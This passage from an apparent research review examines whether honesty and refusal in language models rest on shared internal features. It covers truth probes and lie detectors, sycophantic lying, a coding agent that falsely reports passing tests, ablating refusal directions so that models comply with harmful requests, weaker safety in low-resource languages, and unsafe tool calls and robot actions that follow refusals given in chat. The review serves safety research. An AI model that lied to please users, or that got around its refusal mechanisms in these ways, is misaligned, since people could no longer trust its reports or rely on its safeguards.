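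Park fitted a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the new cities in Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distance as when it didn't. In the example Park examined most closely, which combined distance with perimeter, the new cities were off the map. A network trained on Atlantis from the start of pretraining placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean was not the problem. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference, so lack of capacity was probably not the problem either.

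Park's explanation is that a network can use a shared map to compute its answers while further training bypasses the map. Gradient descent changes each weight in whatever way reduces the error on the current examples. It may not move the new cities to the right place on the map if some other change gets the distances right. If the same is true of the model in the honesty example, a feature for "matches the evidence" could serve both medicine and code, and honesty training on medical conversations could still change the medical answers in ways that bypass that feature.

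This is a hypothesis, and Park calls the findings correlational. It also rests on only one divergent task, distance, out of seven tasks in a small transformer. The crossing task also has low CKA, but only because it was never learned alone. We don't know how common divergent tasks are in language model training.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Park raises the possibility that the seven-task network's map was less unified than it looked. The idea comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which argues that good performance can hide badly organised features. The paper calls a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, as when a network counts apples with one mechanism and bricks with another. A representation is entangled if things that should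 be independent affect each other, as when the setting that changes a person's hair colour in an image generator also changes the leaves in the background. The paper hypothesises that standard training tends to produce both. If so, a broadly trained model could be honest about drugs and about code for unrelated reasons.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the image. Displaying each hidden neuron's activations as an image shows how the network builds the picture. On the website Picbreeder, people bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them. One network bred this way draws a skull. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard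 training method, to train a network with the same architecture and new random weights to draw the same skull.

The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or close one eye, and most such changes left the skull symmetric, whereas similar changes in the trained network smeared the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other images. They also examined combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once, in case the trained network had an order that single neurons and weights didn't reveal, but the disorder remained.

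This is good evidence that identical behaviour can come from very different features, but much weaker evidence about broad training, because each network learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues reply that a picture stands for a model's entire behaviour, with each pixel as one input and its colour as the response. That analogy covers the number of inputs but not their variety. A network that draws one skull needs little extra capacity to store the left and right eyes separately. If it had to draw thousands of different skulls, a single rule of symmetry would save a lot of capacity. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and leave open whether more examples would eventually unify the representation or only fracture it further.

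The comparison also changes several things at once. The bred skull came from a network that grew gradually under human selection, with no fixed target. Its ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like skulls, and Kumar and colleagues think this order matters most. Pretraining mixes arithmetic with calculus, so a language model may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has general arithmetic to reuse. On this view, learning everything at once could itself cause fracture. Park's crossing task is a small-scale counterexample, because training on other tasks at the same time built the features it depended on and made it learnable.

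For language models, much of the evidence that Kumar and colleagues offer is behavioural. GPT-3 added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three trials, but when given three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine all three times. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but in April 2025 its successor GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a sequence and failed every time when the sequence consisted of words. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4's features may have unified or that it may simply have learned more special cases. That is a fair point, but it means that these tests can support the hypothesis and can't count against it.

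Kumar and colleagues cite analyses of language models' internal workings, which found that the models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one general method. Some of these rules apply only within a certain range of numbers. This is more direct evidence of fracture in broadly trained models, though it concerns arithmetic rather than values.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, also examined networks from the inside, and they describe the result as a reason for optimism. They trained small transformers to predict sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 432 symbols, where each symbol combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only ten, two per process. Before training, it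 took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variation in the networks' activations. After training, it took 11, and the directions for different processes were close to perpendicular. Larger networks, with ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, so that tracking each process separately became inaccurate and the best predictions required information about how the processes were related. The networks still went through a stage with about ten dimensions first. When the noise was heavy, they later added dimensions and their predictions improved. Transformers seem to be biased towards keeping independent things separate, which partly provides the simplicity bias that the argument for shared features depends on.

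The experiment is strong evidence against entanglement but provides less evidence about fracture. All five processes contributed to every symbol, so the network had no separate contexts, like medicine and code, in which to learn the same process twice. Shai and colleagues also measured activations, whereas the disorder in the skull network was most obvious when Kumar and colleagues changed its weights. Park's results suggest that this difference matters, because a network with a tidy map in its activations could still put new cities in the wrong place when training changed its weights. Shai's and Kumar's findings may therefore both be correct for what each team measured.

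The small networks provide qualified support for the idea that broader training leads to shared features. When several tasks depended on the same hidden state, training on more of them made that state more prominent, preserved information that narrow training could lose and, in Park's networks, let several tasks use one map. But in Park's experiment and in the image study, the researchers built the common state into the data, so they knew the tasks had something to share. Nobody has built such a state into a language model's training data, and researchers would have to test the models themselves to learn whether honesty about drugs and honesty about code depend on a common state.

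## Whether language models hold one shared feature for truth

If honesty about drugs and honesty about code depend on a common state inside a language model, the obvious candidate is a feature for truth. Researchers have looked for one mostly by fitting linear probes to fully trained models, and their results conflict, partly because they use different labels. Some probes separate true statements from false ones, some separate a model's correct answers from its mistakes, and others separate honest answers from lies. A lie here is a statement that contradicts what the model asserts when it has no reason to deceive. By this definition, the coding agent that sees two tests fail and reports success is lying.

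### Probes trained on one dataset and on forty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, to fit two kinds of linear probe to a chat model with 7 billion parameters. On new TruthfulQA questions, the probes were right 82 and 77 percent of the time. On eight other datasets they averaged 54 and 51 percent, where guessing would get 50 percent and asking the model whether an answer was correct got 63 percent. The probes had therefore mostly found something peculiar to TruthfulQA.

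Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested them on three kinds absent from the training data, such as summarisation. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent, compared with 65 percent for asking the model directly. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples in each. They interpreted these results as support for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single flat boundary in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. The probes were still wrong about 30 percent of the time, although some of those errors probably concern facts the model never knew, which no probe could recover.

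### The dispute over orthogonal directions

A year later, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and for each dataset they trained a probe to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). Most pairs scored below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on two general-knowledge datasets, which scored above 0.7 and transferred well to each other's data. Training on six datasets did not fix transfer to the seventh, and a more flexible, nonlinear probe did no better.

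"Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space used here would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would still be weak alignment. The labels also matter, because a wrong guess about an obscure date and a slip in a long calculation probably leave different traces. A model could therefore have several features for its own errors and still have one for whether a statement is true. Neither point explains the failure to transfer to a seventh dataset as easily.

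Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. On their hypothesis, one model contains directions that separate truth from falsehood in every domain, directions that work in several domains, and directions that work in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, with true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built two sets of unusual lies:

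- **Sycophantic lying.** The model answers a science question. A user who claims a relevant doctorate then proposes a different answer, and the model switches to it.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement now breaks the instruction, so it counts as the lie.

The probes were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest example above a randomly chosen dishonest one. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. Probes trained on any one of the five ordinary types transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lying.

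A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying and tested on the ordinary types had an AUROC of about 0.28, where chance is 0.5. It ranked the dishonest statement as more honest about 72 percent of the time, so anyone using it as a lie detector would tend to trust lies and suspect honest answers. The probe still carries information about truth, because reversing its output would raise the AUROC to about 0.72.

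The labels explain much of this reversal. The probe's training data labeled true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have scored 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that tracked whether a statement fits the instructions would have scored 1, because a true statement fits a request for a fact. The actual score was between the two, somewhat closer to the 0 expected from tracking literal truth.

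Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together. It performed well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probes, and they conclude that a general direction exists even where a probe trained on one domain fails on another. That direction has to rank true statements above false ones when the user asks for a fact and below them when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so it can't represent literal truth alone.

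### How orthogonal probes and a general probe can coexist

Cosine similarity counts every neuron equally, including neurons that hardly vary. A fitted probe can put large weights on such neurons because they barely affect its output. Suppose a medical probe has weights (1, 3, 0) on three neurons and a code probe has weights (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 1/10. But if the first neuron has a variance of 1 and the other two have a variance of only 0.01, both probes are in practice reading the first neuron. Ying and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

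similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. In the example, with the neurons varying independently, the similarity is 1/1.09, or about 0.92.

This measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. For example, probes for definitional and empirical truth had a cosine near zero, yet transfer from one to the other scored 0.99. The 98 percent is less surprising than it sounds, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, and one of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there. Still, the result shows that a low cosine alone is poor evidence of separate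 features.

Probes can also be nearly orthogonal because each domain has its own signal in addition to a shared one. Suppose the average difference between true and false statements is (1, 3, 0) in medicine and (1, 0, 3) in code, and every neuron now also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The first neuron carries the shared signal, which is weaker than the signal specific to each domain. We can use these two differences as probes, along with a combined probe that is their sum, and calculate how each would score. We can then repeat the calculation for a model with no shared signal.

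| Probe and test | AUROC with a shared signal | AUROC without one |
|---|---|---|
| Medical probe on medicine | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Medical probe on code | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Combined probe on medicine or code | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Combined probe on law, with its own separate signal | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The combined probe does well on its training domains in both models, because a sum of two unrelated signals can work in both domains. So good performance on every training domain shows that a common direction exists, but not that the domains share a feature. Azizian and colleagues saw something similar in real models, where a probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the specialised probes and about as well as their sum.

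Testing the probe on an unseen domain avoids this problem. In Ying and colleagues' study, a probe for one of the five ordinary truth types works on the others, so those types do share something. Liu and colleagues' probes also generalized to unseen domains, though modestly, while Azizian and colleagues' probes mostly failed to.

Even then, the model might not use the shared direction. Ying and colleagues found the general directions in a smaller Llama model, removed them from the activations, and fitted new probes to what was left to find directions specific to single domains. They then pushed the model's activations along each kind of direction while it answered factual questions. On average, pushing along the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 percent, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. They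 suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects using only plain factual statements. The researchers averaged the difference between true and false statements over five topics, such as inventors and chemical elements, and used it to change a model's verdict on statements about a sixth. In the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, this moved the verdict between 61 and 83 percent of the way to a fully confident opposite answer. The model therefore seems to use a shared truth direction when asked to judge simple facts. The weak results for the more general direction may be due to the sycophantic examples mixed into it, as Ying and colleagues suggest.

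### Layers, tasks and what the probe data leaves out

Whether researchers find a shared direction also depends on which layer of the model they examine. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10, these probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." A probe that tracked whether the city and country belong together would produce these results. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both forms. Researchers who examined only one layer could therefore have concluded that the model has no general feature for truth, if the layer was early, or missed the failure on negated sentences, if it was later.

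Task difficulty limited transfer even in the later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on statements about cities. But a probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the layer's activations did contain the information. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on that task did poorly, which suggests that the model had not worked out whether the statement was true, and no shared feature can make a model honest about a claim it could not check.

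A probe also needs training data that separates truth from whatever usually accompanies it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the accuracy of published truth probes with the accuracy expected from the wording of the statements alone. One probe was trained on sentences saying that one number is larger than another, then tested on sentences using "smaller". It was 7 percent accurate on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent accurate on a 70-billion-parameter one. A probe that relied only on wording would score 0 percent, because a pair of numbers that makes one sentence true makes the other false. When the training data included both kinds of comparison, the probe was 97 percent accurate at judging Spanish translations, compared with 49 percent expected from wording alone. That result is hard to explain unless number comparisons and translations share a feature.

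Truth also usually coincides with obedience, because chat models mostly tell the truth when they follow instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by asking for a sum in square brackets and comparing a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.5, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. A probe trained on almost 130,000 responses scored 0.03.

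To fix this, they added training examples with instructions to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer was the disobedient one. The resulting probe scored 1.0 on the bracket test, as expected given its training. More usefully, it scored 0.976 at telling true from false answers when the model had instructions to play a character such as a flat-earther. A similar probe trained without the disobedient examples scored 0.885. As with the graders who weighed honesty and pleasing the user alike in every domain, more variety helps only if it includes cases where the two properties conflict.

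*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of more varied training data depends on the kind of variety. On Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves, probes for Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on others. Training on all the other datasets together, which added new kinds of lie, raised the score on a new dataset to 0.850. A second method needs no labelled lies and instead compares a model's activations as it plays honest and deceptive characters. Expanding the set of questions for the same characters from 30 about workplace situations to 150, most of them more varied in topic and format, slightly lowered the average score, from 0.899 to 0.881.

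### Breadth of probe data and breadth of model training

Most of these experiments did not change the model. When Liu and colleagues went from one dataset to 41, they gave the probe more varied data and so found a better direction in the same activations. Their probe's success shows that the direction exists, but not that broad training of the model created it, since a narrowly trained model might contain a similar one. To find out, researchers would have to train several models, some on more varied data than others, and fit the same probe to each, as Park did with maps of cities. Gains in honest behaviour after reinforcement learning, as in the health-only experiment, don't answer the question either.

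One theory of how training produces a truth direction doesn't involve task variety. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two statements from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. After a false claim, a model can therefore predict the next claim better if it tracks whether the text is reliable.

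In one experiment, small transformers were trained on pairs of facts in which either both were correct or both were random. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. After about 7,500 batches, a direction separating true from false appeared quite suddenly. At about the same time, the networks became less confident in the correct fact when the one before it was false. The same thing happened with English sentences about a single relation, such as where people work. Narrow training was therefore enough to create a truth direction within one domain.

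Ravfogel and colleagues left open whether such a direction would carry over from one relation to another. Their theory suggests it might, if texts that are wrong about medicine also tend to be wrong about other subjects. One could test this by training networks on many relations, giving some networks data in which errors cluster across relations and others data in which errors cluster only within each relation.

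Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model to judge whether answers were correct. On the eight other datasets, it was right 57 percent of the time after fine-tuning on TruthfulQA alone and 78 percent after fine-tuning on the 41 datasets. The broader training also used far more examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Their original probe, fitted before the broad fine-tuning, was right 69 percent of the time on the original model and 75 percent on the fine-tuned one, so varied training seems to have made an existing direction clearer. But the model was learning to judge answers, which is different from learning to be honest.

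For lying, the nearest evidence on training comes from comparing base models, which have only been pretrained, with the chat models developers make from them. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. In two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.74 before post-training and fell afterwards to 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one. After post-training, the models represented sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, even though post-training typically includes many kinds of task. Qwen models showed the same shift only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Because the comparison covers all of post-training, it can't isolate the effect of breadth, but it does show that further training can weaken sharing as well as strengthen it.

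The feature for plain factual truth hardly changed between the base and chat models. Du and colleagues found that probes trained on a base model's activations performed within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own probes when tested on the chat model, on all six topics. This is consistent with the previous finding, because a chat model can keep one feature for whether a simple statement is true even as its activations when it gives in to a user become less like those for an ordinary falsehood. That is a problem for the coding agent with two failed tests, since a feature for ordinary falsehood may barely respond to a lie told to please the user.

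## How far refusal carries across languages, tools and robots

Researchers can use refusal to test whether a shared feature is enough to make a behaviour generalize to new situations. They find an internal refusal signal in one setting, check whether it appears in another, and count how often the model refuses in each. The signal is usually a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. It reflects both whether a request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it, and either can occur without the other.

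### One refusal signal in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and computed a refusal direction in each. The directions were roughly parallel. Removing the English direction from a model's activations made the model comply with far more harmful requests in every language, and removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. Adding a direction made models refuse more. These results are better evidence of a shared feature than most truth probes provide, because changing the direction changes what the model does in other languages.

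Despite the shared refusal direction, the models were safer in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2 percent of the harmful requests in English, 4 percent in German, 29 percent in Korean and 83 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. The harmful requests that the model complied with did lie between the harmful and harmless groups. However, the paper's overall score for how well the two groups separate fits this explanation poorly. Yoruba scored 0.32 and German only 0.22, although Llama refused almost all the harmful requests in German.

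Yoruba was the only language in that study that clearly lacked training text and language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The model complied with 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, and removing either made the model comply with nearly every harmful request in both languages. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and removing it made the model comply less often in Bashkir.

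A small rise in compliance can be misleading when the model already complies with nearly everything. Ivanova therefore measures the effect of removing a direction as a share of the room left to rise:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.247 to 0.719, an effect of 0.63. The effect was 0.30 in English but zero in Tajik itself. The Tajik direction apparently overlaps with the shared one.

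Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The refusal signal can therefore still produce refusals in these languages, at least partly, but harmful requests rarely activate it. For Bashkir, the resemblance to English was strongest at later layers than the one where Ivanova intervened, so the model may detect harm too late for its usual refusal mechanism, though this is a guess. Ivanova tested only one model and used machine translations that no native speaker checked. Ivanova also counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance, presumably including muddled ones.

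Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to strengthen the shared mechanism through training. They looked for "safety pathways", pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that are active together, or affect one another, when the model refuses harmful requests. English shared some of these pathways with each of the other languages. Disabling the shared pathways in Qwen3 8B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33 to 92 percent on one benchmark, while disabling the same number of random ones changed almost nothing.

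The researchers then trained less than 1 percent of each model's parameters, those on the English safety pathways, using refusals in English and in translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 40 to 2 percent in Bengali and from 49 to 1 percent in Swahili. Across five languages left out of the training, the average success rate in Gemma 2 9B also fell, from 10.1 to 3.9 percent on MultiJail, a second benchmark. Training on English alone carried over less reliably. In Qwen3 8B, the success rate on MultiJail was 23 percent after English-only training and 8 percent after training on several languages, although the multilingual data probably also contained more examples.

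It is less certain that the shared pathways explain these gains. In Llama, training randomly chosen pathways cut the success rate of MultiJail attacks from 32 to 9 percent, close to the 5 percent that Miao and colleagues reached by training the safety pathways. Most of that gain must therefore have come from the training data. In Qwen, however, training random pathways barely helped. The models still answered most harmless requests that sound dangerous, though Qwen's refusal rate on them rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent.

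### From refusing in words to refusing in action

A language model can act by writing a tool call, a structured instruction that other software carries out, such as one to transfer money or change a student's grade. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to these calls. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and come in matched sets of three: a chat request, a similar request with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Fixed rules classified a call as unsafe if, for example, it lacked a required approval.

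| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call | The same, under pressure | Refusal signal weaker with tools | Unsafe calls repaired by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | Yes | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | Yes | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | No | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | Yes | 34% |
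| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | Yes | 90% |

The 66 percent is the worst case, and the models only wrote the calls; no software executed them. Even so, refusal in chat was a poor predictor of whether a model would make an unsafe call. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to follow a refusal in chat with an unsafe call. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) narrowed the gap in all five models, but Qwen still made unsafe calls for 39 percent of the requests it had refused in chat.

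Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts also named specific tools, so their experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept each request the same and changed the setup in steps. Telling a model it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools lowered refusal in all eight open models, even when the instructions asked for an ordinary written answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 percent of harmful requests in chat, 40 percent when shown the tools and 10 percent when instructed to act.

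Other experiments found the same gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that violations rose from zero in chat to as much as 85 percent once models had tools. A model can also refuse and act in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, saw this in all six frontier models they tested. In 219 of these cases, the system prompt stressed safety. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that 34 percent of the tool calls seven open models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. The tool only fetched web pages, so the calls did little damage, but anyone reading only the refusals would have missed them.

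### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

This gap may arise because tools keep the shared refusal feature from activating, or because refusing an action takes more than that feature. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds a threshold of 3, and a harmful request in chat produces a signal of 5. If tools lower the signal to 2, the model complies, and restoring the signal to 5 brings the refusal back. If tools instead raise the threshold to 6, a signal of 5 is no longer enough. Both changes can also happen together. If the signal falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 6, restoring the signal to 5 still doesn't make the model refuse.

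Gupta and colleagues' results look most like this combination. In four of the five models, the refusal signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action than in chat. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. But restoring the signal to its chat level repaired only 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models, mostly because the model made no call at all. At least 80 percent of the calls that remained were still unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Gemma, the fifth model, is only a partial exception, because it made few unsafe calls before the signal was restored and nearly all of its repairs also came from making no call.

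These figures may understate the role of the shared feature, because the direction that Gupta and colleagues measured captured refusal imperfectly. Removing it made three models refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In every model except Command R, removing it also changed responses to harmless requests more than a standard check allows. Refusal may depend on other directions or layers that the repair didn't touch. The unrepaired calls therefore suggest, but don't prove, that refusal needs something besides the shared feature.

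The best evidence that a feature can exist without being activated comes from the format of tool definitions. Developers usually describe tools to a model in a rigid, code-like format. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the refusal direction from chat separated harmful from harmless requests in three open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 in the full agent setup. Rewriting the tool definitions as plain text raised it to 0.89, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.78. The format therefore lowered the AUROC more than the information about what the tools could do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use may have taught models to treat the format as a cue to act.

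Four models then judged each request using plain-text definitions before acting with the usual ones. On average, refusal of harmful requests rose from 24 to 71 percent. It reached 45 percent when the check used definitions in the usual format, so some of the gain came from asking the model to judge first. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, refused more harmful requests with the usual format (66 percent) than with plain text (57 percent).

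Rodríguez and colleagues provide the main evidence that refusal needs more than the shared feature. Like Pan and colleagues, they found that a direction from chat still carries information about harm when tools are present, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. But when requests had similar readings on this direction, models refused them less often with tools than in chat. The gap was 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings. Models refused nearly all harmful requests in chat, but with tools they tended to refuse only when the reading was much higher. In seven of the eight models, the reading also depended on partly different neurons in the two settings.

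A higher threshold for stopping an action would help explain why restoring the signal repaired so few calls. It would also explain Gupta and colleagues' results for Llama, where the signal was no weaker with tools, yet 23 percent of the requests refused in chat still led to unsafe calls. Tools probably both weaken the signal and raise the threshold. In Bashkir and Tajik, the simpler explanation, that the feature is inactive, accounts for more of the failures, since adding the English signal restored many refusals.

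Training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text can reduce unsafe tool calls. When Nawal and colleagues did this, the models in three cases made fewer unsafe tool calls for the same requests and still used tools for harmless ones. Some unsafe calls remained, and each result came from a single training run. Including tool definitions in the safety training is a more direct remedy.

### Robot control

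Controlling a robot is even further from ordinary chat. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models five unsafe instructions for a two-armed robot. One was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, and another was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The models refused 73 percent of the time when a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text. In simulation, they refused 25 percent of the time when they controlled the robot by writing a program, and 19 percent when they saw camera images and directed the grippers themselves. On a real robot with the same gripper controls, six of the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but did not refuse in any of its trials on the real robot.

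Failure to recognise the objects can't explain all of this. Three of the tasks involved the can on the burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a power bank in a pot of water. The models refused these tasks 172 of 210 times when a text prompt named the objects and asked for a robot's plan, but never when they were given the same names and controlled the simulated grippers.

Sun and colleagues studied transcripts rather than activations, but their examples suggest that refusal can fail at different points. In 174 real runs where models went along with putting the can on the burner, they never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although they cite these dangers when asked in text. A harm feature can't prevent an action if the model never works out that the action is dangerous. In other runs, the relevant information was available. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of ammonia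 and bleach in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour both chemicals into one cup. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to stab the doll in every text sample, but tried to do so in every simulated trial where the prompt identified it.

When told to stab the doll, models on the real robot refused before moving in 69 trials. In 35 of these, the reason was that the doll might be a real baby, which had little to do with the instruction itself. The doll is also a debatable test because stabbing one harms nobody. Sun and colleagues also used only one wording for each task.

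Training on the actions themselves can reduce such failures. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a real robot arm controlled by π0, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. After training on safe tasks alone, the robot completed 46 percent of the safe instructions and 40 percent of closely matched dangerous ones, so its skill transferred to the dangerous tasks without matching caution. Adding refusal examples to its training cut dangerous completions to 0.4 percent, with no loss on the safe tasks. The experiment covered only three families of task, and a low completion rate doesn't show that the robot refused because of the danger, since it could also have started a task and failed to finish it.

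## How training one value changes other values

So far, transfer has meant a behaviour carrying over to a new setting, such as refusal carrying over from chat to tool calls. Developers also depend on transfer from one value to another because, as the pilot study *may research note* points out, nobody can list every desired value. Training a model to be honest might make it more careful about privacy, or less willing to comfort someone, or neither.

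### Forty-nine values, one at a time

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how training one value changes others. (They are not the team that trained truth probes on 41 datasets.) They reduced the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave to 66 fairly specific values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise is tempting, fixing only the code that the user asked about, or not sounding preachy.

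The team trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using two methods. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. For each value, the team gathered 4,000 pairs in which one response clearly followed the value more closely. Public datasets contained enough such pairs for only 49 of the 66 values. The second method, supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic examples per value, covered all 66, but the comparison between methods uses only the 49 values that both cover.

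To test the models, Liu and colleagues wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions. In one, a gardener with no time for research demands a yes or no on whether to prune some roses before a frost, but the published advice conflicts. One possible action is to answer confidently and say there is no need to ask a local expert. Another model rates how far each response supports a given value, and the tested model's score for that value is the average rating over all scenarios involving it, from 0 to 1.

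If *a* is the score for a value before training on some other value, and *a*′ is the score afterwards, then

transfer = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises

transfer = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if the score falls

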